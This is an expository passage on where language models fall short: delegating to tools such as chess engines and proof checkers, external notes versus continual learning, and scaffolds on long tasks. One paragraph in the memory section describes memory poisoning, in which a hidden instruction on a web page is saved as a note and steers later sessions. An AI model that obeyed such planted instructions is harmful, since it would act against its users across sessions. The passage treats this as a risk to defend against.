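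| Help | Opponent always plays the engine's first choice | Opponent plays whichever of three replies the student handles worst |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| o3's description | 0.604 | 0.513 |
| Chess manual | 0.573 | 0.531 |
| Stockfish plays instead of the student | 0.722 | 0.722 |

A language model can therefore turn engine output into advice that people can use, although the students still played well below the engine's level. The manual worked slightly better when the opponent left the expected line, but the difference between the two texts was small compared with the variation among students. The students had the advice for the puzzle they were playing, so the study doesn't show whether they would play better the following week. Lasting improvement may need a different kind of help, such as leading questions. In *StudentSim* (2026), models acting as tutors receive similar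 engine output, and asking the player such questions is one of their four styles.

Ratings by other models are a poor substitute for tests on people. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), model judges rated model-written explanations above human-written templates, but their ratings did not predict how much human readers learned. Hebbar and colleagues found a similar weakness in an earlier automatic judge of chess commentary. They gave it 264 explanations in which at least half of the checkable claims were false, and it rated about 40% of them highly for relevance.

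### Rooks that move only three squares

Suppose two friends agree that a rook may move at most three squares at a time. The FEN for the endgame stays the same, because it records where the pieces stand and not how they move. Stockfish therefore analyzes the position under the standard rules and still gives king to g3 with mate in three, and nothing in its output shows that the rules have changed. Under the new rule, a rook on d1 no longer checks the king on h1, which is four squares away. White can take the pawn on e4, and the mate doesn't happen.

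A language model can at least read the new rule, since the rule is ordinary text. It might notice the problem with the rook on d1, but it would then have to find a move without Stockfish. Someone could instead adapt the engine. Fairy-Stockfish, a program derived from Stockfish, lets people define many chess variants in a settings file, and a programmer can add rules that the file doesn't allow for. The engine would still need a new way of judging positions, because a rook is worth about five pawns in ordinary chess but less with such a short reach.

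A chess engine is even less useful in other games that require planning. Epoch AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game in which players first build a deck of 24 cards. Across 30 playthroughs, the models mostly handled the game's main form of attack better than random play but worse than human experts, and they didn't improve. They also tried too few kinds of deck, although the best possible score with the strongest deck may be twice that with the weakest. Stockfish can't represent any of these choices. Gemini 3.1 Pro's skill at chess doesn't seem to have carried over to this game either.

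### When handing over a task works

Delegation works well when the model can state the problem in a form the module accepts, a program exists that can solve it, and someone can check the answer. Ordinary chess meets all three conditions because a FEN string describes the position, Stockfish finds a strong move, and another engine can check it.

A model can also hand over arithmetic, once it has chosen the right calculation. Suppose a shop takes 20% off a coat and then another 10% off the reduced price. A model that enters 20 + 10 into a calculator gets 30, but the real discount is 28%, because the customer pays 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the original price. Repeating the sum would give 30 again. Working through the discounts on a $100 coat would reveal the mistake, since the price falls to $80 and then to $72.

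Formal proof is the clearest case of an answer that can be checked. A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a proof written in its own language and rejects the proof if any step fails. The model or a search program still has to find the proof. The translation into Lean can also go wrong. For example, Lean treats 3 − 5 as 0 when working with natural numbers, because they don't include negative numbers. A model could therefore prove a different statement from the one the mathematician intended, and Lean would accept it. The mathematician still has to read the statement and its definitions, but not every line of the proof.

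A business decision is much harder to hand over. Suppose a bakery owner is considering opening a second shop. If the shop would cost $12,000 a month to run and make $4 on each sale, a calculator can work out that it needs 3,000 sales a month to break even. But the owner also needs to know whether those customers will come, how many of them would otherwise have gone to the first shop, and whether the manager can run both. A planning program could turn the model's estimates into a precise recommendation, but the recommendation would be no better than the estimates. The outcome would also take a long time to appear and be hard to judge, as with the choice between job applicants.

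As a result, nobody can close the gap today by connecting an existing solver, the way they can with chess. The gap isn't necessarily fundamental, though, because people learn to make such decisions fairly well, and a better-trained model might too.

### Models that build the missing module

A model that can program can write its own engine. For the game with short-range rooks, it could code the rules, limit rooks to three squares per move, and add a standard method of looking ahead. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this approach in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025). A language model read a game's rules and some examples of play, then wrote a Python program that listed the legal moves and worked out their results. A standard search method used the program to choose moves. The researchers tried ten games, four of which they had invented for the study.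 In nine, the system did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when choosing moves directly.

Newer models can also work out rules that nobody has given them. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another, and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model described each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. This is good evidence that models are not limited to using tools that people have prepared for them.

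An informal contest shows how hard it can be to separate a model's skill from the contribution of its tool. Freedom Bunker's *FINISH HIM* (2026) describes a tournament in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra each wrote a program to help it play the fighting game Mortal Kombat II. The programs could describe the fight and press the buttons, but the models had to choose the moves. After two practice games, Claude found that one of its attacks never worked because the character first had to crouch for seven frames. It had also measured the damage from another combination, and its program began recommending that combination whenever it was possible. GPT's referee objected that the code was now choosing the tactics. The organizer limited Claude's program to factual descriptions and restarted the final, which Claude won six games to none.

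One contest is weak evidence about which model is better. But Claude had learned something about the game by experiment and put it into a reusable program, so the tool contained knowledge that no engineer had supplied. For games like this, the lack of an engine is not a fundamental gap, and the model may be able to close it on its own.

Games suit this approach because they give quick, clear results. A model could also write a simulation of the bakery's neighborhood, but it would have to rely on its own guesses about customers. Running the simulation for a thousand simulated years would show what follows from those guesses, but not whether they were right.

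### An engine absorbed into a network

Developers can also train an engine's skill into a network's weights. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024). They used Stockfish to evaluate the legal moves in positions from ten million games, which gave about 15 billion examples. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these evaluations. The network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest chance, without playing out the moves that might follow. Against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes.

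This experiment rules out architecture as the reason a general language model plays chess like a beginner, because a fixed number of layers is enough for grandmaster-level blitz, even without a scratchpad. Training is the more likely obstacle, since ordinary text contains far fewer than 15 billion evaluated moves. The recent rise in unaided ratings also supports this explanation. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes Google's models as relying on pattern recognition to narrow down the moves they consider, as people do, instead of on brute-force calculation.

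A network trained this way also learns more than a list of answers. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a chess transformer of the same size and tested it on positions very different from those in its training. It consistently chose legal moves, and it found good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, it adapted its strategy to some extent but played worse than programs that search ahead.

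The chess transformer shares some of Stockfish's limits. It reads only a position, so nobody can tell it about a rule change, such as rooks now moving three squares, and it outputs evaluations without reasons. A general language model trained on the same evaluations might combine the skill with its knowledge of language, but its developers would have to change its weights. The chess transformer's success is therefore evidence against the claim that the gap is fundamental, but it doesn't show that modules are enough to close it.

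The method also needs reliable answers to train on. Stockfish could grade 15 billion moves because it was already very good at chess. No program can reliably grade decisions about opening a second bakery, so developers would have to train on what happened to real shops, or on the opinions of people who might be wrong.

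## External memory and whether notes can replace learning

A person who opens a second bakery learns a lot from its first year and judges a third location differently. A language model in ordinary use can't learn this way, because its weights stay the same however long it advises the owner. It can keep notes, but people disagree about whether good notes could replace this kind of learning.

According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel has called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that AI companies won't solve within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed. Khoja and Hiscott thought continual learning was the only gap that needed a breakthrough, and GPT-5 scored zero on it in the test they analyze. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more optimistic and has suggested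 that longer context windows might be enough.

### Looking facts up instead of memorizing them

For plain facts, an external store has a clear advantage. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, compared models that memorize facts in their weights with models that look them up. A counting argument limits the first kind. A model with P weights of b bits each has at most 2ᵇᴾ possible settings, and it needs a different setting for every database that it might have to memorize. If a database covers n people, and attribute a can take |Vₐ| values, then

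P ≥ (n / b) × Σₐ log₂|Vₐ|.

The databases in the experiments gave each invented person a birthplace (7 possible values), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100), so describing one person takes about 31 bits. Earlier research suggests that language models store about two bits per weight in practice, so memorizing a million people would take at least 15.6 million weights.

Houliston and colleagues prove that a transformer with at most eight layers can answer questions about people from a database of any size, because the steps involved don't get harder as the database grows. The model identifies the attribute in the question, writes a query, copies the person's name into it, and then copies the returned value into the answer.

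Experiments with very small models supported both results. Memorizing took about eight extra weights per fact, whereas the model size needed for lookup stopped growing at about 1,000 facts. Below that number, models with the lookup tool tended to memorize the answers and did badly when the researchers swapped in a new database. They learned a general way of writing queries only when there were too many facts to memorize easily. So a model can have a good module and still not learn to rely on it, which is a problem for premise 4.

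Houliston and colleagues also trained six existing models, with 135 million to eight billion weights, on up to 50,000 invented facts. Memorizing the facts made the models worse at choosing a sensible ending for a passage, a rough test of general language ability. The smallest models declined most, but even the larger ones got worse beyond about 10,000 facts. Learning to use the lookup tool took fewer than 20 training steps and left this ability almost unchanged.

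The damage to other skills is probably a bigger problem than limited capacity. At two bits per weight, a model with eight billion weights could store the four facts about roughly 500 million people if it stored nothing else. What a new employee learns in the first week would fit easily, but training has to add it without harming what the model already knows.

These experiments mostly involved facts with no pattern. When the researchers made members of the same family likely to share a birthplace, address and occupation, the model needed fewer weights to memorize the facts, because it could store the pattern instead of every case. A model that has learned such a pattern could also make a good guess about a cousin who isn't in the database, where a lookup would find nothing.

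External stores are also easier to manage. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, point out that people can read a stored entry, restrict it to one user or delete it without affecting anything else. A fact in the weights is much harder to find and remove.

But a store can also carry an attack from one session to the next. If an agent reads a web page with a hidden malicious instruction and saves it as a note, the instruction may affect every later session that retrieves the note. Xu and colleagues cite one attack that planted instructions 98.2% of the time. Even if each outside page has only a 0.1% chance of leaving a malicious note, the chance of at least one after 1,000 pages is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, unless someone filters or deletes the notes. Training on the agent's experience has a similar weakness, and the effects of an attack are harder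 to undo.

### Memos and internalized memory

Xu and colleagues think that retrieval was the right choice for products, but that developers are wrong to treat it as learning. They call stored text a memo and reserve "internalized memory" for a lasting change in the model itself. A model's output depends on its weights θ, which training changes, and its context C, which notes change. If an agent only takes notes, its weights are the same after t sessions as at the start (θₜ = θ₀), so without its notes it is exactly as capable as on the first day.

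A lesson written in a diary helps only if the writer opens the diary at the right moment, whereas someone who has absorbed the lesson always has it with them. Xu and colleagues also cite a 1981 study of how people sort physics problems. Novices grouped problems that looked alike, such as those with an inclined plane, while experts grouped problems that depended on the same principle, such as the conservation of energy. A novice with a larger file of solved problems would still search it for problems that look similar.

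Notes leave the weights unchanged by definition, but this doesn't show that they work less well than learning. A scaffold can load the same file into every session, so the model may never have to work without it. Good notes can also state the general principle instead of describing one case. To show that notes lack something, Xu and colleagues need a claim about performance, and they offer a theorem as that claim.

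### How many examples a store would need

Suppose a pharmacy's software covers 100 drugs, and a newly discovered rule determines what happens when a patient takes two of them together. There are N = 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. An external store holds the correct results for n of these pairs, and the software always answers correctly about those pairs. For any other pair, the model has to work out the result from the examples it retrieves.

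Xu and colleagues assume that the model's accuracy on these other pairs never exceeds some ceiling c below 100%. Its accuracy over all pairs is then at most

[n + (N − n)c] / N.

Reaching a target accuracy t therefore requires

n ≥ N × (t − c) / (1 − c).

With a ceiling of 60% and a target of 95%, the fraction is 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875, so the store must hold at least 4,332 of the 4,950 pairs. With 200 drugs, it must hold at least 17,413 of 19,900. The requirement grows with the square of the number of drugs and also depends heavily on the ceiling.

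| Ceiling on accuracy from context | Pairs the store needs for 95% overall |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4,703 |
| 60% | 4,332 |
| 80% | 3,713 |
| 90% | 2,475 |
| 94% | 825 |
| 95% or more | None |

As Xu and colleagues say, the bound disappears once the model can reach 95% on unfamiliar pairs from its context alone. They note that longer contexts, better retrieval or a written rule could all raise the ceiling.

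A learner that changes its weights may need far fewer examples, because the number depends on how complicated the rule is, not on how many drugs there are. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that multiplies a and b, adds a secret number s, and keeps the remainder after division by 101. If 7 and 9 give 80, then s must be 17, since 63 + 17 = 80. That one example is enough to work out every other pair. For instance, 20 and 6 give 36, the remainder when 120 + 17 = 137 is divided by 101.

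This comparison favors the learner, which is given the form of the rule in advance and only has to find s. A language model with the same hint in its notes could also work out s from one example, write down the finished rule and apply it with a calculator. Its ceiling would then be close to 100%, and the theorem would not apply. The theorem assumes that a suitable learner can find the rule and that the model can't infer it well enough from context. Both assumptions have to be tested for each task.

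Results from earlier experiments are mixed. In one study that Xu and colleagues cite, agents that stored their reflections in weights did better than agents that stored them as text, and the difference was larger on unfamiliar types of question. In another, models generalized about equally well whether they were trained on a few examples or given those examples in context. Xu and colleagues did not test their argument on a leading model.

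One proposed test of the claim about performance would have an agent work in a field for many sessions, meeting each concept only by itself, and then give it problems that combine the concepts. Researchers would compare retrieved examples, retrieved rules, weight updates and a mixture of these, with the same budget for each. If an agent with fixed weights consistently kept up with one that could update its weights, the claim would be false for that field.

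### A textbook on a subject the model has never seen

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a more radical argument in 2026. Suppose developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a language model's training text. After training, they put several linear algebra textbooks into the model's context window and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, however much it wrote on a scratchpad.

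The concepts of linear algebra build on one another. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without understanding matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without knowing what a matrix is. A model that hasn't learned linear algebra and is given textbooks on it has to make sense of all this in one forward pass to write a useful first token. It gets another pass for the second token, but its weights haven't changed, so it has to process the textbooks as if for the first time. Its own notes don't help, because they are just more text about concepts it doesn't understand.

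A student with the same books would make progress, mostly because her brain changes as she reads. After a few weeks, a sentence that used to be meaningless describes something familiar, and she can use it to understand the next one. If she sent her notes back in time to herself on the first day, they would hardly help, because she would still have to spend weeks learning the subject.

Byrnes uses "real" continual learning to mean growth in understanding, as opposed to keeping track of information. For example, AlphaZero became an expert at board games by playing against itself and updating its weights. Byrnes argues that a transformer trained to predict a learning program's moves and then frozen could not achieve the same result. It might copy how the program plays now, but it could not keep improving over millions of further moves as the program would. Similarly, no scratchpad would let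 a 15-year-old skip the 20 years it takes to become a world expert.

Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so Byrnes relies on indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which suggests that models depend heavily on concepts from training. Some people doing very original work report that models fall back on familiar ideas, much as Karpathy found with the unusual chatbot program. Models also have more trouble with private codebases that are complicated and unlike anything online. This evidence fits the theory, but it also fits the weaker view that models learn new concepts from context slowly and unreliably.

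### Whether written steps can build understanding

In the discussion that followed, one respondent argued that writing gets around the limit on serial depth, the number of computing steps that must happen one after another. For example, the model might work out in its later layers that a matrix describes a way of transforming space, and write this down. On the next pass, its early layers could start from that sentence. With suitable training, the model might learn to write explanations it can use especially easily, and to try another when one doesn't help.

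Byrnes replied that the textbooks already contain such sentences. If no text could explain eigenvectors to the model within one pass, the model can't write one that does.

The respondent also argued that a model's stored activations can act like updated weights. As a transformer reads, each attention layer saves two lists of numbers for every token i, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Later tokens use a query q to draw on them. In a simplified form of attention, the result is

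Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ · q) = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q.

The expression in parentheses is a matrix that the model builds from the text, and it multiplies q as a matrix of weights would. Reading therefore changes how the network processes later text, even though the trained weights stay fixed. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that this kind of attention can imitate steps of ordinary training, but they point out that the change is lost once the context is gone.

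The stored activations are also limited because information in them can pass only from earlier layers to later ones. If an idea first forms in layer 80, layer 5 can use it on the next token only if the model has put it into words. Byrnes considers this a serious bottleneck for ideas that build on one another. The respondent agreed about the limit but thought words might carry enough information.

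Neither side knows how many layers a new concept takes. A network with 100 layers could easily handle a chain of ten concepts if each took two layers, but it would fail if each took 20. The answer probably also depends on what "understanding" has to include. A model can multiply matrices by following a written definition, one entry at a time, just as it can follow the five cups through a long list of swaps. It is harder to see how written steps would let it recognize that a problem about vibrating bridges is about eigenvectors, because an expert usually sees this at once and can't list the steps.

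Some evidence suggests that models can form simple concepts while their weights stay fixed. GPT-6 Astra worked out the hidden rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games, invented its own shorthand for them, and used notes it had written to help choose its later moves. This doesn't fit well with the idea that new notes stay meaningless to the model that wrote them, though the rules are much simpler than linear algebra.

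The respondent's last point was that much valuable work needs few new concepts. Statistics, computer science and machine learning already have well-developed ideas, and a researcher who knows them all can find a great deal to improve. Byrnes largely accepts this kind of point. A person who had read billions of lines of code could do many eight-hour programming tasks by combining familiar ideas, without learning anything new, just as anyone can imagine a pink fuzzy microphone falling into a stadium full of rabbits. Byrnes also doesn't conclude that language models are stupid or can't become superintelligent. If most jobs need few new concepts, the missing ability may matter less to employers than the linear algebra example suggests.

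### What the proofs of late 2026 add

When Byrnes wrote, mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not found useful new ways of thinking about a problem. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus that had been open since 1991. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November and was found with AI.

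These results show that AI can solve extremely hard open problems without the continual learning a mathematician does over a career. Andrew Lampinen had already argued in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) that language models can still reach new insights, even though a mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently.

The proofs are weaker evidence about new concepts. A correct proof can use ideas close to those in the training data, since the prover might have combined known methods in a way nobody had tried. But the later steps of a long proof build on results the prover has only just established, so such a proof counts against the strongest version of Byrnes's claim, that text about anything new stays unintelligible. Byrnes could reply that a new result about familiar objects is more like the pink microphone than the invention of the matrix.

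To settle this, mathematicians would have to identify which definitions or methods in the proofs have no close precedent. Researchers could then give those parts of the proofs to a model trained before the proofs appeared and test whether it can use the ideas on new problems. If it can, a model can use a new concept without a change to its weights. How the prover got its skill also matters, because developers train models on large numbers of mathematical problems before release, and what a model learns in training is not evidence that it can learn during use.

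### Eight ways to learn after training

Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, compared notes and weight updates directly. They took one small model, Qwen3-8B, and gave it training material in stages. After each stage they tested it on every stage, including earlier and later ones. They tried eight methods with the same computing budget in each test, and five of them produced the clearest contrasts:

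- GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's standing instructions and keeps the versions that score best.
- ACE keeps a playbook of written advice and adds or drops entries.
- SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, trains the weights on correct answers.
- SDFT also trains the weights, but pulls the model's predictions toward those it made before the current stage.
- GRPO has the model make several attempts at each problem and adjusts the weights to favor the better ones.

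The first test used questions about choosing tools, company finances and biology. The second used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. In the third, the model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days. In the fourth, which used somewhat different models, agents carried out chains of tasks in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email.

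| What changed | Result with notes or instructions | Result with weight updates |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it during the biology stage | SDFT finished at or above its starting score in all three subjects |
| Individual facts | GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 | GRPO gained 1.6 points on average; SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
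| A market, year by year | GEPA and ACE got worse at predicting later years | SDFT reached about 62% on later years; GRPO got worse |
| The agent's own surroundings | ACE raised success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5% | SFT raised a smaller model from 0% to 40.0% |

The scores for facts are F1 scores, which measure how closely an answer matches the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. GEPA's best score on new facts was only 0.24, so no method learned them well.

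No method performed best in every situation. SDFT keeps the model close to its earlier predictions, which preserved old skills when the subject changed but made it harder to replace facts that had changed. GRPO was better at replacing facts but did poorly on share prices, where a good prediction often turns out wrong by chance, which makes the reward misleading. Harrington and colleagues conclude that continual learning consists of more than one ability, and that prompt-based methods alone are not enough in most of these situations.

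The results are weaker evidence against notes than this suggests. When the model moved from finance to biology, GEPA kept rewriting the same instructions. A scaffold could have saved a copy of the finance version and reloaded it for finance questions. GEPA also received no reward for keeping unchanged facts right. None of the eight methods simply looked facts up in an up-to-date store, which would be the obvious choice for facts that change every month.

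The share-price test is harder to reconcile with the idea that notes can replace learning. GEPA produced generic textbook advice on financial analysis, which did not help with later years. The useful signal was weak and spread over many reports, so there may have been no rule that was easy to put into words. Weight updates can combine thousands of small hints without stating any of them. But SDFT's result is uncertain too, because few later years remained for testing by the end of the sequence.

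The Gmail agent tests are the closest to ordinary work, and both approaches helped there at every chain length. But after training, the smaller model still succeeded on only 6.7% of ten-step chains. It had learned from a stronger agent's successful attempts, so its improvement doesn't show that it could have learned as much from its own experience. All the tests used small models, and most ran without a chain of thought. Stronger models may well take better notes and lose less when their weights change.

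### The case for better notes

The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that long context windows, good summaries and detailed documentation can give models most of the practical benefits of continual learning without any breakthrough. The author is fairly confident that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, partly because updating weights during use tends to cause forgetting or make only tiny changes. Companies may also prefer to keep private information in files they control.

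The essay, subtitled *When Memories Get Good*, describes how models misuse notes. In the author's experience, Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about apples because it was at the start of the model's context, while Claude ignored the note. The author expected such improvements to make notes "quite useful" during 2026 and 2027.

Developers could also train models to take better notes. The model would attempt a task, write notes, and then attempt a related task with those notes in its context. Rewarding it for both results would teach it to record what helps later. This proposal is only a sketch. Training would still change the weights, but the model could then learn about a particular workplace without further weight updates. This training might also help agents pass on discoveries like those a programmer makes halfway through a project.

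Lampinen thinks new training damages a model's earlier skills less than researchers used to believe. Older experiments used small networks, which often lost earlier skills when they learned new ones. Larger networks lose less, especially after training on a lot of varied text. Developers already train language models in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. Even when performance on an old task drops, much of the knowledge often remains in the network, and a little retraining of the last layers can restore performance.

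Lampinen sees cumulative learning as the larger weakness. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and the new concept may also improve their grasp of the old ones. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks but still don't learn a new field as efficiently as that training would suggest. They often learn a new task well within one context, but there is no general method for carrying that skill into the next.

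Lampinen sees two ways forward. An engineering solution that combines notes, retrieval and occasional training on the notes might be enough, though the main obstacle may be the cost of updating a large model often or separately for each user. Alternatively, AI systems might need to work more like the brain, where connections change over timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime and no sharp line separates the present conversation from everything learned before. That might require a different kind of network.

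### Turning a document into weights

The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares today's models to people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new lasting memories. It argues that methods for moving what a model reads into its weights may be closer than most people assume.

Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana AI published in February 2026, is one such method. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to adjust a model. Instead of changing a large matrix of weights W, developers leave it alone and add the product of two thin matrices:

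W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Developers normally find the numbers in B and A by training on examples. Doc-to-LoRA instead uses a second network, called a hypernetwork, that takes a document as input and produces B and A almost immediately. The hypernetwork has learned to approximate the values that training would have produced. The model can then use the document's contents without having the document in its context.

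When a respondent brought this up, Byrnes called it a cool idea but not "real" continual learning. There is good reason to doubt the idea, because if the hypernetwork reproduces what the model would have done with the document in its context, the adjusted model will understand the document no better than before. For example, a model that couldn't follow a linear algebra textbook in its context wouldn't follow it any better if its weights imitated that context.

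Repeated weight updates might change this. The system could encode the first chapter in its weights, then use the updated model to read the second. The limit on what one forward pass can work out would then apply to one chapter at a time. Byrnes doubts that a closed system of language models could build up new concepts this way. Another respondent suggested that the updates would have to be much larger than current ones, perhaps as large as the model itself.

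Other researchers have built replaceable parts for the network itself. Hazy Research's *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025) describes blocks that store facts inside a transformer. Storing F facts takes a number of weights roughly proportional to F log F, which is as few as theory allows. When the researchers replaced one block with another, the transformer used the new facts. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by calculating the weights of such a block directly, without training.

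Whether these systems are add-ons is partly a matter of definition. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) treats weights and external stores as two places where a system can keep what it learns. A hypernetwork is a separate component that developers can attach to an existing model, and they can remove the adjustment it produces. If attaching one closed the learning gap, the gap would be an engineering problem, and defenders of the add-on view could fairly claim success.

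However, they would have to give up premise 3, which requires only that a module exchange text with the model, because Doc-to-LoRA changes how the model processes every token. They would also lose much of the appeal of notes, because nobody can read Doc-to-LoRA's adjustments line by line or delete one sentence from them. Xu and colleagues suggest keeping such adjustments separate for each use, so that people can switch off a bad one, and leaving raw or temporary information in an ordinary store.

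## Choosing and combining modules on long tasks

An agent can have a good scratchpad, memory store and code interpreter and still fail at a long task because it uses them badly. Long tasks therefore test premise 4, that the model can run its modules, and premise 1, that its faculties are separable.

### What a coordinator has to do

Suppose a bakery chain asks an agent why its online orders fell in March. The agent can query the sales database, run code, search the web and keep notes. It suspects a new competitor, but several searches find nothing. It has to notice that it is stuck and switch to another module, perhaps the database, with a query that could reveal the cause, such as how orders changed for each payment method. If the database shows almost no card payments after March 12, the agent has to judge whether customers stopped using cards or the records are incomplete. If it finds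 that the card system failed, it has to drop the competitor theory, even though half of its draft report is about competitors.

The database and the search engine worked properly throughout. Success depended on the coordinator, the part of the system that decides what to do next. In most current agents, the coordinator is the language model, with some help from rules in the scaffold.

Adding one more module does not improve these decisions. If engineers connect a weather service, the agent has another possible cause to investigate and no better way to choose among the causes. If they instead add a second model to review the agent's work and suggest the next step, the agent needs the same skill to decide what to show the reviewer and whether to follow its advice. A scaffold can set the timing by calling the reviewer every hour, but the agent must still judge whether the reviewer is right about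 the card payments.

A reviewer may still help if it finds errors more easily than the agent does.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Researchers can separate a scaffold's contribution from the model's by running the same model in two scaffolds. The nonprofit METR did this for its measure of an agent's "time horizon", roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's general scaffolds with products that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models.

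METR's simplest scaffold, ReAct, lets the agent take an action, see the result and repeat. Triframe is more elaborate. Before every action, one call to the model suggests a strategy, several more propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Claude Code can start subagents, which are separate runs of the model that handle part of a task. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both give the model long instructions, including advice to keep a to-do list.

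Claude Code and Codex did not do measurably better than ReAct and Triframe. METR repeated each comparison on many random resamplings of its data. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the resamplings, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5%. Both products normally have a person checking in, but METR's agents worked alone.

Some of the failures were in coordination. In one run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realized at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR's researcher suspected that the model was reluctant to uncheck items on its list. Another task limited how often Opus 4.5 could query a function, and several times it used up most of its queries with a script that didn't print the results.

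Other comparisons show large effects. *The Harness Effect* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Claude Opus scored 42% with a minimal scaffold and 78% in Claude Code on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. Vaughan attributes the whole difference to the scaffold. But developers may also train a model to work well with their own scaffold, in which case some of the difference is due to training.

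Every leading model scored below 1% on the games of ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. OpenAI later found that the low scores were partly due to the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

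OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed this by keeping the model's reasoning and summarizing long histories instead of cutting them off. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra both ways, at six levels of reasoning effort.

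| Reasoning effort | Scaffold keeps only notes the model chooses | Scaffold keeps reasoning and summarizes long histories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With only its notes, Astra scored 45 points higher at maximum effort than at low effort. When the scaffold kept Astra's reasoning, the effort setting made almost no difference, probably because Astra no longer had to work out each game from scratch. Memory and reasoning therefore partly substitute for each other, so the value of memory depends on how much the model reasons. This fits Herd's idea that faculties affect one another better than it fits a strict version of premise 1. Engineers could still improve the memory without changing anything else, and that may be enough separation for building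 a system.

The better scaffold let the model see its own earlier thoughts, as OpenAI's models are trained to do, but gave it no information about the games. Leaving out something the model needs can greatly hurt its performance, but once a scaffold provides the basics, extra structure may not add much. This may explain why METR found so little difference.

Scaffold design can still matter beyond that. In *Continual Harness*, Karten compared two scaffolds that update an agent's skills as it plays. With the same model on the public games, one scored 20.54% for $774 and the other scored 8.25% for $5,674. Most of the difference came from the first scaffold using fewer actions.

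### Calls that rescue an answer and calls that spoil one

A tool can turn a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both effects for a tool that enlarges part of an image. They trained two small models that can read images, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, on about 15,000 questions and rewarded them only for correct final answers. They tested the models with and without the tool at 21 points during training.

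The net benefit of calling the tool is the share of answers it rescues minus the share it spoils:

P(wrong alone) × P(call | wrong alone) × P(right after call) − P(right alone) × P(call | right alone) × P(wrong after call).

For example, suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right without the tool. When it has the tool, it uses it on 30 of the 40 questions it would otherwise get wrong, and gets 12 of them right. It also uses the tool on 30 of the 60 it would otherwise get right, and gets six of them wrong, so its score rises from 60 to 66. If training cuts those six new errors to two, the score rises to 70 instead, although the model is no better at using the tool on the questions it gets wrong without it.

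Something similar happened in the experiment, where more than 70% of the change during training also appeared when the models had no tool. Training without the tool produced almost the same unaided accuracy as training with it (64.4% against 63.6% for Qwen2.5-VL, and 67.8% against 68.1% for Qwen3-VL). The models' tool use improved mainly by doing less damage.

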